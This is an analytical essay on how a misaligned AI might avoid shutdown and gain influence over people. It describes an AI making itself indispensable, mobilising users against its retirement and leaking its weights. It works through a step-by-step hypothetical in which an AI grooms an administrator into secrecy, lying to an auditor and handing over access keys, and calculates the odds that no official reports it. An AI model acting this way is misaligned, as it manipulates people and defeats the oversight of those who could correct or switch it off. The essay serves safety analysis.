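In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested at once, many under the slogan #keep4o. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) translates a comment from a Japanese user who said they had cried all morning over the loss of a model that felt like a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

Attachment was only part of the reason for the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts, of which 402 (27 per cent) expressed a personal bond with the model. In 93 of those, the writer also depended on it for practical purposes. Other people had spent months learning its quirks and building their work around it, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts.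 About 15 per cent described experiences with GPT-4o, a similar share concerned trust in OpenAI and its response, and 11 per cent were about organising the campaign.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o after all, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT has so many users that this was still hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February. Other companies' software could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface.

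The campaign was still going in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By then some supporters had begun demanding that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run GPT-4o if the company would not. The person who proposed this complained that OpenAI considered the model obsolete enough to retire but too valuable ever to release.

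So users won a delay of about six months, but giving in was easy for OpenAI. The model was already running, keeping it available pleased paying customers, and there was no urgent safety reason to refuse, although GPT-4o's flattery had already caused trouble. A company that believed a model was dangerous would presumably hold out longer. But nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o organised its own defence, and a misaligned model could coach its supporters and tell them apart from people who merely disliked the new version. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

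Out of affection for GPT-4o, the campaigners were asking OpenAI to release its weights openly, which OpenAI had not agreed to do. If the model were misaligned, this demand would matter more than the delay, because anyone with suitable hardware could run a published model and no company could then switch off every copy. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes influence over people as a weak link in other dangers, including the escape of a model's weights.

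### Organisations that cannot switch it off

The police commissioner can depend on his system without feeling any attachment to it, because replacing it would mean a month without patrol rotas. Suppose that leaving a misaligned system in place would do £100 million of damage, and that replacing it would cause £2 million of disruption. He should replace it if he thinks there is more than a 2 per cent chance that it is misaligned. If the force comes to rely on the system so heavily that replacing it would cost £40 million, he needs to be more than 40 per cent sure. Evidence that would once have been more than enough to justify replacing the system is now too weak, though the danger is the same.

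An AI could therefore protect itself either by hiding the evidence against it or by making itself harder to replace. Hiding evidence is deceptive, and an auditor may discover it. But taking on more work and doing it well looks like good service, and no single month's records could show whether the system was trying to become indispensable or was just being useful.

Organisations have kept software they knew to be faulty for this reason. The British Post Office used accounts from its Horizon computer system to prosecute hundreds of the people who ran its branches. In 2019 the High Court found that defects in Horizon could cause false shortfalls in those accounts. The Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon in 2025 because it had not managed to replace it, even though the system had no aims and people were not fond of it.

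Some organisations do not know which AI models they depend on. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-4o and several related models from its API on 14 January 2027, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that their plug-ins may be running on one of them, GPT-4o mini, without their knowledge. Someone can fix a broken plug-in in an afternoon, but a hospital or tax office that discovered such a dependency while trying to shut down a misaligned system might have to turn the system back on.

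This dependency also spreads between organisations. If the courts, the prosecutors and the prison service all exchange files through the commissioner's system, he can't remove it without their consent, and each can truthfully reply that it could not work without the system. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment describes a further stage, in which people have lost their roles in these institutions and with them much of their ability to change course. The commissioner has not reached that stage if he still employs officers who could draw up a rota. He could test this by having them do it for one week each year with the system switched off.

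## Gradual commitment: small steps towards a large concession

Gradual commitment means moving a person by small steps, each of which makes the next easier to accept. The police commissioner's force probably came to depend on its AI system this way, with the system first suggesting changes to the patrol rotas, then drafting the rotas, and a year later drawing them up alone. The commissioner might well have refused if the system had asked for the whole job on its first day.

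Taking one step can make the next easier in at least three ways, which writers on persuasion often conflate. The first is self-perception. People infer what they favour from what they have done, so someone who has signed a petition concludes that they care about the cause. The second is the desire to justify past sacrifices. People carry on because stopping would mean that they had wasted their money, effort or reputation. The third is the loss of a clear point at which to refuse, which requires no change in the person. If every request is only slightly larger than the last, anyone who objects to the tenth has to explain why they agreed to the ninth.

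### The foot in the door

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on what they called the foot-in-the-door technique. In the first, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked to send five or six men round for two hours to list every household product in their cupboards. The agreement rate was 52.8 per cent among women who had answered eight questions about soap three days before, compared with 22.2 per cent among those who had received no earlier call.

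Yu-kai Chou's *Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, a guide for product designers, also gives results for two other groups. Of the women who had agreed to answer the soap questions but were never asked them, 33.3 per cent accepted the visit, as did 27.8 per cent of those who had only heard a description of the survey organisation. Doing the small favour seems to have mattered more than promising it. But each group had only 36 women, so the gap of about 31 points between the highest and lowest rates has a margin of error of roughly 21 points.

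In the second experiment, the researchers asked residents to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. Seventeen per cent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had already agreed to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. People who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed much more often than the first group. Self-perception could explain this, because signing might have led them to see themselves as people who help with civic causes.

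Later studies found much smaller effects. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), which combined the existing experiments, found a correlation of only 0.17 between the earlier request and later agreement, even under the best conditions. That corresponds to roughly 58 per cent of people agreeing to the later request if they had received the earlier one, and 42 per cent if they had not. The technique worked only for requests to help others, and its success depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. The analysis did not find that more demanding first favours worked better, although self-perception theory predicts that they would.

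Burger (1999) concluded in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that several processes operate at once, including commitment, conformity and resistance to pressure. The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski raised another problem with the self-perception explanation. People grant some requests and reject others every day, so it is unclear why one call about soap should change how a woman sees herself.

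*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes an attempt in Poland and Ukraine to repeat Freedman and Fraser's original experiment. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. Nobody has reproduced an effect as large as the original one.

A misaligned AI would often need people to do something wrong, which differs from asking them for favours. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined experiments in which people did, recalled or imagined one good or bad act and then had the chance to do another. Starting with a small prosocial favour increased agreement to a larger one by 0.44 SD. But 132 results from 14,443 people provided no reliable evidence that one bad act leads to another. People who started with a bad act were more likely to do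 something good afterwards, as if to make amends.

In studies that gave people a chance to misbehave, an earlier good deed increased misbehaviour by 0.25 standard deviations, though selective publication may have inflated such results. An AI that wanted an official to break a serious rule therefore could not count on a minor breach to prepare him for it. It might do better to present each step as a way to help someone.

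### Milgram's thirty switches

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the most famous case of people taking small steps towards something terrible. An experimenter told each participant to punish a learner's mistakes with electric shocks, using a row of 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. In the first published version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

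Milgram's switches seem designed to remove any clear point of refusal, since a man who has just given 195 volts has little reason to refuse to give 210. But Milgram never had people begin at 450 volts, so we can't tell from his results how much the steps contributed. The learner's protests could also create a clear point of refusal. In several versions he first demanded to be let out at 150 volts, and participants who disobeyed were more likely to stop there than at any other level.

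The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science, rather than out of passivity. Their evidence includes how people responded to the phrases the experimenter used when they hesitated. An appeal to the needs of the experiment worked much better than "you have no other choice, you must go on", and in a partial replication published in 2009, everyone who heard that order refused.

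It is also unclear whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) lists his work among the classic studies that archival research has challenged. One archival reanalysis, by Gina Perry and colleagues, found that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts.

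If Haslam and Reicher are right, an AI would get further by enlisting people in a cause than by relying on the momentum of small commitments. Claude Opus 4.5 took that approach with the junior researcher in the simulated office.

### What a failed prophecy cost

Kelly mainly examines the case that psychologists most often use to illustrate how people justify past sacrifices. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that committed members kept their faith after the flood did not come, and sought converts more eagerly than before.

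Festinger attributed such behaviour to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. A man who has given up his job for a prophecy can reduce this discomfort by finding a way to keep believing it.

Kelly used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that this account of the group is largely false. Its members had sought converts for months before the date, and afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also influenced events. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, and on the night the prophecy failed he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, followed him outside. When Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not risk doubting. Riecken then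 went back in and announced that his faith had returned, and Martin wrote a new message saying that the group's goodness had averted the flood.

Laughead's reply describes almost perfectly how people justify past sacrifices, but he was answering a researcher who was trying to get reassurance from him. Kelly found no record that Laughead promoted the failed prophecy in later years. He and Martin kept believing in messages from aliens, but Kelly does not count this as persistence because many people in their circle already held such beliefs. Their past sacrifices may have kept them in that circle even though they dropped the failed prophecy.

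Not everyone thinks that Kelly's findings overturn the wider theory, according to a report in The Debrief quoted in SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025). The theory also rests on laboratory experiments, but a standard one only partly held up when 39 laboratories repeated it in 2024. Students who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the position they had defended. The theory predicts that they would move further when the instructions stressed that they were free to refuse, but they did not. Writing something down can apparently shift an opinion a little, for reasons that remain unclear.

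### Prisoners' essays and victims' deposits

Chinese captors in Korea relied heavily on writing. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, drawing on Schein's research, describes how they began with statements that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that the United States is not perfect. A prisoner who agreed might then have to list some of its faults and sign the list. Later he would read the list to a discussion group and expand it into an essay. The captors could broadcast the essay with his name attached, and other prisoners would know him as a collaborator.

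All three mechanisms could work on such a man. He had written the words himself, so he might conclude that he partly believed them. Once his name was on the radio, taking the words back would not restore his reputation. No single request stood out, because reading a list aloud is only slightly worse than signing it. Cialdini adds that the captors kept the prizes in their essay contests small, such as a few cigarettes, so that a winner could not tell himself he had written only for the reward.

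Like the captors' other methods, this one produced far more statements than believers. The men were also captives, so the small steps cannot fully explain the statements.

Romance-investment fraud uses similar steps on people who are free to walk away. It often begins with a message that seems to have reached the wrong number. After weeks of affectionate conversation, the stranger mentions a profitable investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The victim deposits a small sum, watches it grow on a fake trading site, and may be able to withdraw some of it. He then deposits larger sums. When he tries to take out the rest, the site demands a tax or a fee, and after he pays it, the site demands another. Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024.

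The fees resemble a sales tactic called low-balling, in which the seller raises the price after the buyer has agreed. Burger and Caputo (2015) give the example of a car dealer who "discovers" that the car must cost $500 more. They note that some experiments found the tactic had no effect. A fraud victim has a stronger reason to pay than the car buyer, because refusing means accepting that he has lost all his earlier deposits.

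Self-perception probably matters little in these frauds, because the victim seems to earn money from the first step, and such incentives tend to weaken the foot-in-the-door effect. The successful withdrawal falsely suggests that the site is honest. Later, the victim continues mainly because of the money already paid in.

People who control other people's money fall for this too. Shan Hanes, who ran a small bank in Kansas, lost his own money in a cryptocurrency fraud and then took funds from his church and an investment club. In the early summer of 2023 he sent the fraudsters $47.1 million of the bank's money, and the bank failed. The fraudsters did not need access to the bank's computers, because Hanes could order the transfers himself.

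### From advice to an irreversible act

An AI could lead one employee through a similar sequence. Suppose that an administrator in the commissioner's computer department starts asking the force's AI system for advice, and that the system's goal is permanent access to the servers.

| What happens | What makes the next step easier |
|---|---|
| It gives her good advice about a dispute with her manager | Ordinary trust, which it has earned |
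| She shows it confidential emails so that it can advise her better | Self-perception: she now sees herself as someone who confides in it |
| It suggests keeping their conversations private, because colleagues might misunderstand | No clear point of refusal: she was already being discreet |
| She lends it her login for an afternoon to avoid some paperwork | Past cost: reporting the loan would also expose the emails |
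| An auditor asks about the login, and she says that she used it herself | Past cost: she would now have to admit a lie |
| She gives it permanent access keys, which it copies elsewhere | None needed, since the system no longer depends on her |

The request for secrecy matters most, because from then on nobody else can see where the steps are leading. Her reason for going along also changes. At first she likes the advice, but by the end she is afraid of what an investigation would find. If the system hints that it might reveal what she has done, it is coercing her.

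Small steps also have drawbacks for the system. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole chain succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time, so gradual commitment is worthwhile only if the final request would be less likely to succeed when made directly. Each step also leaves a log entry and gives the person being influenced another chance to mention it to a friend.

No published experiment has tested whether an AI can lead people through small steps to a large concession over months. The eight-week stealth experiment found no sign that small effects accumulated, but its chatbot kept repeating one mild argument and never asked for anything larger. Chou reports two field experiments from 2026 in which people disclosed more when sign-up forms began with the least private questions and ended with the most private. This is a milder kind of escalation, because filling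 in a form takes minutes and puts nobody's job at risk.

### From suggestion to unreviewed action

An organisation can give up a decision in stages even if no one hides anything. Suppose a police commissioner's AI system begins by suggesting how urgently officers should respond to each emergency call, and a dispatcher decides. After six months, dispatchers are changing only 2 per cent of its suggestions, so the force makes the system's rating the default unless a dispatcher objects within a minute. A year later, the system assigns officers without waiting for a dispatcher, and a manager reads a monthly summary that the system writes.

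Self-perception explains little here, because a police force has no single view of itself to revise. The effort and reputation already put into the system matter more, since the commissioner has praised it in public and moved half the dispatchers to other jobs. The lack of a clear point at which to refuse matters most. Each change has a sound business case, and nobody is ever asked whether a machine should decide which calls the police answer first.

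The last stage is also harder to reverse than the others. While dispatchers review the ratings, their corrections show how often the system is wrong. Once they stop, the force no longer collects the evidence that could justify resuming the reviews.

People already delegate consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026, and its results imply that about 37 per cent involved such tasks. It classed 56 per cent of tasks as consequential or higher, but a third of the conversations contained no task. Anthropic's August 2026 release, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, reports the share as over half of conversations, but that figure applies only to conversations with a task.

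People can hand over a task and still make the decisions themselves. Shao and colleagues found that the person led the work in 72 per cent of conversations. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21 per cent of the most trivial tasks and 13 per cent of the most serious ones, and the serious conversations were nearly twice as long. By these figures, people used high-stakes output without visibly changing it in about one conversation in a hundred. That estimate may be too high, because people can edit a text after they close the chat.

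These results fit the suggestion stage, but they cover only two weeks, so they cannot show whether people are moving towards later stages. They also provide little evidence about organisations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the sample excluded business customers, and Shao and colleagues did not include products in which Claude acts as an agent. Claude also classified the conversations. The researchers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with their labels on ten test conversations for each question, which is a small check for a quarter of a million conversations.

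Other figures do show people delegating more to Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that the share of conversations in which users gave Claude a job and let it run with minimal input rose from 27 per cent in late 2024 to 39 per cent in August 2025. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces figures showing that human interventions per coding session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so stepping in less often may have been sensible.

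Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for newer users, according to notes on the same study at jc-aiwiki. Instead of routinely approving actions, they seem to step in when something looks wrong. That works against visible mistakes, but a misaligned system would try to keep its actions looking right.

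*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes a survey in which many respondents wanted AI to do much of a task but leave final approval to them. One wanted it to work autonomously but added, "I want to approve and review major changes". A series of small changes could add up to a major one without this person's review, because no single change would count as major.

### Where escalation breaks down

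An escalating series of requests can fail when one of them reveals where the series is going. Milgram's participants were most likely to stop when the learner demanded his release, and Chou warns that people who notice the escalation may become less willing to agree than if they had not been asked for smaller things first. An AI that needs only a password can hide its aim until the end, but one that needs an official to cancel an audit of the AI itself has to make a request that looks suspicious no matter how many smaller requests come before it.

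A pause between requests can help because it gives a person the chance to think about the whole sequence, or to spend time with people who are not part of it. The pause probably doesn't weaken the commitment itself, since the 1984 analysis found that the foot-in-the-door effect did not depend on the time between requests. One of Martin's newer followers went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first failed prediction and never came back. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they suspect fraud, which gives them time to contact the customer.

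An outsider has lost nothing so far and has agreed to none of the earlier steps. When Hanes asked a customer of his bank for $12 million to help get his money back, the customer recognised the fraud and refused. Disagreement among those in authority can also stop the escalation. In one of Milgram's versions, two experimenters began contradicting each other at 150 volts, and none of the 20 participants went more than one step further.

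But the outsider has to see the whole sequence of changes. An auditor who examines only the latest change to the emergency system will find a small change supported by good figures. The commissioner could ask her to compare which decisions the system makes today with which it made two years ago, and then consider whether he would have approved all the changes at once.

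## Winning a few decision-makers or many followers

A police commissioner can sign an order, but that alone would not give a misaligned AI lasting control of a country. The AI would also need either more people with authority or a public that objects to its removal. It could win over people with access, such as a developer who can turn off its monitoring, an executive who decides where to deploy it, or an official who can license or ban it. Or it could build so much public support that a government would lose votes, or a company customers, by shutting it down, as in the memetic cocoon scenario.

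An AI that tries to win over a few decision-makers may need only a dozen people, but they must hold the right positions, and each must do something specific while it still matters. Many of them also have colleagues whose job is to check their decisions. An AI that seeks many followers can use almost anyone and needs little from each, but followers can mostly only block things. A million devoted users might make a minister afraid to switch the AI off, but they couldn't give it the password to a data centre.

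### Fifty analysts and a coin

The best evidence about winning over a few decision-makers is a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical work of separating causes from coincidences, to analyse data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to offer its advisory service to every farm or close it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

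Before making a recommendation, each analyst had to settle four questions of method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crops per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms at one level, after adjusting for their differences, or compare how they changed over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
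- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to large producers

An expert could defend either answer to each of the four questions. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on all four and on the recommendation, and the analysts did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

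On the four questions of method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin toss determined about 72 per cent of the decisions. In the rest, the analysts followed their own preferences, which matched the coin toss half the time. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 per cent of the cases where the agent disagreed.

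The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, where its preference shifted choices by 17 points, which could have been chance. But its preferences on the four earlier questions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This is probably because the method affects the estimated gain, and so whether the gain passes the board's threshold. An agent could therefore steer a decision without arguing for it. To do well in its audit, the commissioner's system might only have to persuade the auditor to count its errors per call instead of per serious emergency. Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and with 50 people the 82 per cent figure is rough.

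When the analysts later justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People who accept a good argument often repeat it without saying where they heard it, so these results do not show what Wright (2026) concludes in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, that the analysts passed off Claude's analysis as their own "apparently completely unconsciously". Herdagdelen and colleagues also leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

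Experts also overlooked outside influences on their judgement before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did, but most of the agents denied that the prices had influenced them, unlike the students, who admitted it.

### How far the study reaches

Following the agent was mostly sensible. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the AI-assisted analyses took a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. An analyst who questioned the agent's every choice would have lost some of that benefit for no obvious gain, since both options were defensible.

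This is also the main limit on what the study shows about a takeover. No participant had to do anything improper or risk a job. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The study used only one task, with artificial data, and the researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started. A police commissioner deciding about his own force would know the subject better and care more about the result.

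Expertise might also protect people more in other tasks. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), a study of 20 professionals, found that those who delegated more to an agent finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. It also found that experts more often slowed down to examine the agent's work. In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The two results are compatible, because an expert can catch an invalid solution, but the options in Anthropic's trial contained no errors.

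### Fifty approaches and no report

Any official whom an AI asks for an improper favour might report it. If the AI approaches 50 people and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions.

| People approached | Each reports with probability 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
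| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 61% |

Improper requests belong towards the left of the table, and what looks like ordinary good advice belongs on the right. An official who receives a well-argued memo has nothing to report, so an AI that only gave such advice could influence 50 people with little risk. But approaching ten times as many people would cancel out a tenfold reduction in the chance that each one reports the AI.

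According to Wright, none of the 50 analysts suspected that a coin flip had decided the agent's preferences, although six guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each analyst had a 5 per cent chance of becoming suspicious, there would be an 8 per cent chance that none of them did, by the same calculation as before. The analysts also had no colleagues to compare observations with and no reason to look for a hidden aim.

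The calculation assumes that the officials' chances of reporting are independent, which is doubtful when one model approaches them all in the same way. The approach might be so subtle that nobody would ever report it, or each official might have a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If these two cases are equally likely, the average chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that nobody reports it rises from 8 to about 50 per cent. The outcome would depend almost entirely on which case was true, so a cautious AI that did not know might try a few unimportant people first.

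An AI can also influence a decision-maker who never consults it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long randomised experiment in which patients had access to a chatbot before seeing a doctor. The chatbot's advice leaned away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, and the doctors' decisions moved in the same directions. The doctors still made those decisions, but after hearing from patients who sincerely wanted what the chatbot had recommended. An official might likewise not know that several people petitioning him had asked the same model what to request.

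### Spiralism

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began announcing online that their chatbot had "awakened". *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes what Adele Lopez, an AI researcher, found when she went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand. A persona (a character the model keeps up in conversation) would claim to be self-aware, talk about "the Spiral", a mystical symbol of consciousness and unity among AIs, and then encourage its user to spread these ideas. Lopez calls the doctrine spiralism and traces most cases to GPT-4o.

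The users posted long manifestos that their chatbots had written, and set up forums and websites. They shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few of these on GPT-5, and about half worked. Users also made "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it later or on another company's model. Some users and their chatbots campaigned together for AI rights, and some wrote manifestos in the hope that later models would learn from them. In one case, people passed messages between two personas, which held a long conversation in an encoding that a computer can easily reverse but most people can't read.

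Lopez considers whether this was a deliberate first attempt at takeover, since an AI too weak to seize power might well recruit followers and leave plans for its successors. She thinks it more likely that no human or AI planned it, and that personas that happen to encourage their own spread become more common, as chain letters do. One commenter objected that she had described the texts closely but hadn't explained why people posted them. Someone who believes a conscious being needs help may post strange messages for it out of misguided altruism. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part, but thought many users were also acting on an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. A misaligned AI could exploit either motive.

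Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X (reported in Loupia, *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, 2026). ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users that October (quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026), so this is about one public case for every 80,000 users. The true rate could be several times higher, because the count leaves out people who kept their beliefs to themselves. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that no measurement of the 2025 surge is available yet.

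The spiralists were unusually active for such a small group. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30 per cent of cases led to a project, such as a forum or a manifesto. At that rate, the spiralists Lopez counted would have produced about 3,000 projects. But Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, relays a report in *The Verge* that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. At its height the Unification Church had about as many full-time members in the West as Lopez counted spiralists, but those members lived together, raised money and obeyed a leader.

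Spiralism may have failed to gather an audience because it made every user a prophet, with a private revelation from their own chatbot persona. Lopez found people who were upset that others seemed to have stolen their insights. Someone whose chatbot calls them chosen has little reason to read what another person's chatbot wrote. The movement cooled in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although Loupia wrote a year later that it was still gaining followers.

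### What would organise a hundred thousand people

If one user in 10,000 became a devoted follower, a model with a billion users would have 100,000 followers, but they would be thinly spread. If 40 million of those users lived in Britain, 4,000 of them would be followers, or about six in each of the 650 parliamentary constituencies. A member of parliament could ignore letters from six constituents, but the government would have to respond if all 4,000 followers stood outside one data centre on the morning of a planned shutdown.

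A deadline and a simple demand can bring scattered people together. Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o all learned of its removal at the same time, knew which company to complain to, and could state what they wanted in one sentence. Spiralism had no deadline, and its followers sought enlightenment, which OpenAI could not grant. So announcing an AI's shutdown might itself organise its supporters.

A human leader could also organise the followers by renting a hall, collecting money and vouching for strangers to one another. The research on conversion found that friendship with members mattered more than most other conditions. But the leader would have his own aims, and might take the followers with him if he broke with the AI.

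The AI might also introduce its followers to each other. Their conversations with it would show who was sympathetic, who lived nearby and who had free evenings. To make the introductions, it would need a way to reach people outside a single user's chat, such as sending email or running a group chat. The followers would then form a network whose members could compare what the AI had told them, and they might object to what they found.

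There are many more potential supporters than spiralists. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites a survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Using a chatbot this way does not make someone its follower, and most of these people presumably have no wish to defend one.

Any leader also has to restrain followers who go too far. Moore and colleagues describe a user who came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and therefore felt obliged to kill its employees. One such attack could lose a movement more public sympathy than thousands of peaceful supporters had won.

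### Many copies of one adviser

A human leader has to work through lieutenants, who misunderstand orders, compete with one another and retire. Copies of one AI model tend to behave alike in similar situations, even without communicating. KIberblick reports that when Herdagdelen and colleagues ran their agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. A hundred offices that consulted it separately would mostly get the same answers.

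People who take the model's advice may also become more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made participants' choices converge, especially among people who used AI at least weekly. Of the experts it surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted the opposite. They had some reason to, since a flattering adviser might reinforce each person's existing opinion.

Some plans require copies of a model to share information as well as act alike. If one copy advises the commissioner and another advises his deputy, they can both favour the same policy without any contact. But they can't tell a consistent lie about a particular event unless they share a record of it. A copy has access to other people's conversations only if the developer has given the copies a common memory, or if they can leave messages where other copies will find them, as agents did in AISI's tests. Organisations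 often want their agents to share files and notes so that they can work together, which would also let misaligned copies coordinate.

Agents can already communicate on a very large scale. According to Hyde's *Prophet bots* (2026), Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and gained 1.5 million accounts within four days. The accounts produced about 62,000 posts, only one for every 24 accounts, and 2.3 million comments. The agents also seemed to found a religion, Crustafarianism. Because people set up such agents and can tell them what to write, it is hard to know how much of this the agents would have done unprompted. Nothing Hyde reports suggests that they were pursuing a common plan.

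Being alike helps copies of a model act together, but it also means that exposing one casts doubt on the rest. A political party can expel an official who took a bribe and say that its other officials are honest. When a transcript shows a model manipulating someone, other people can put the same questions to the same model, and every office that uses it has reason to check its own records. The developer can then correct or withdraw all the copies at once. Followers may stay loyal anyway, as many supporters of GPT-4o did after its flattery became widely known, but an official who has signed a bad decision on a model's advice will probably be less forgiving.

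### Where the narrow route is open

Winning a few decision-makers looks more plausible on this evidence, at least where the AI shapes decisions people are already making and doesn't need to recruit accomplices. An agent with arbitrary preferences settled most of the technical choices of 50 trained analysts in about an hour each. Spiralism persuaded a few thousand people to write manifestos that hardly anyone read. The campaign for GPT-4o did better, but it won only a delay and gave the model no new authority. Public attachment could still help an AI that relies on a few decision-makers, because an official who begins to doubt a popular system will hesitate longer before removing it.

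How easily an AI can win over a few decision-makers depends a good deal on who speaks first. According to KIberblick, the agent in Anthropic's trial stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 per cent of decisions, and in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An organisation could require staff to write down their own view before consulting the system, but this would help only partly, because analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up.

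The risk is greater when the same model advises both the person who proposes a decision and the person who reviews it, because their two signatures may then reflect only one judgement. Reviewers may also lose the ability to disagree. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight requires, and that current agents give users almost no tools for the checking that developers tell them to do. It is a position paper and does not test these claims, but they fit what happened to the dispatchers in the commissioner's force.

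For an AI trying to win over a few decision-makers, AI companies are the most valuable targets, because their staff can change the models themselves. *rTaste* (2026) recounts that a 2026 assessment by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. That limits how much an AI could gain there by being given authority directly. It does less to limit the kind of influence the analysts experienced, because agents write much of the code and run many of the experiments that the people who set those budgets rely on.

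## Whether the influence could be detected

None of the 50 analysts in Anthropic's trial suspected that a coin flip had set their agent's preferences. Anyone who compared the 50 transcripts could probably have worked it out, because the agent argued for one option with some analysts and for its opposite with others. Whether people can detect an AI's influence therefore depends on what they can compare. A user can see only her own conversations, a monitor can read the logs, a tester can question the model, and a statistician can follow trends across a society.

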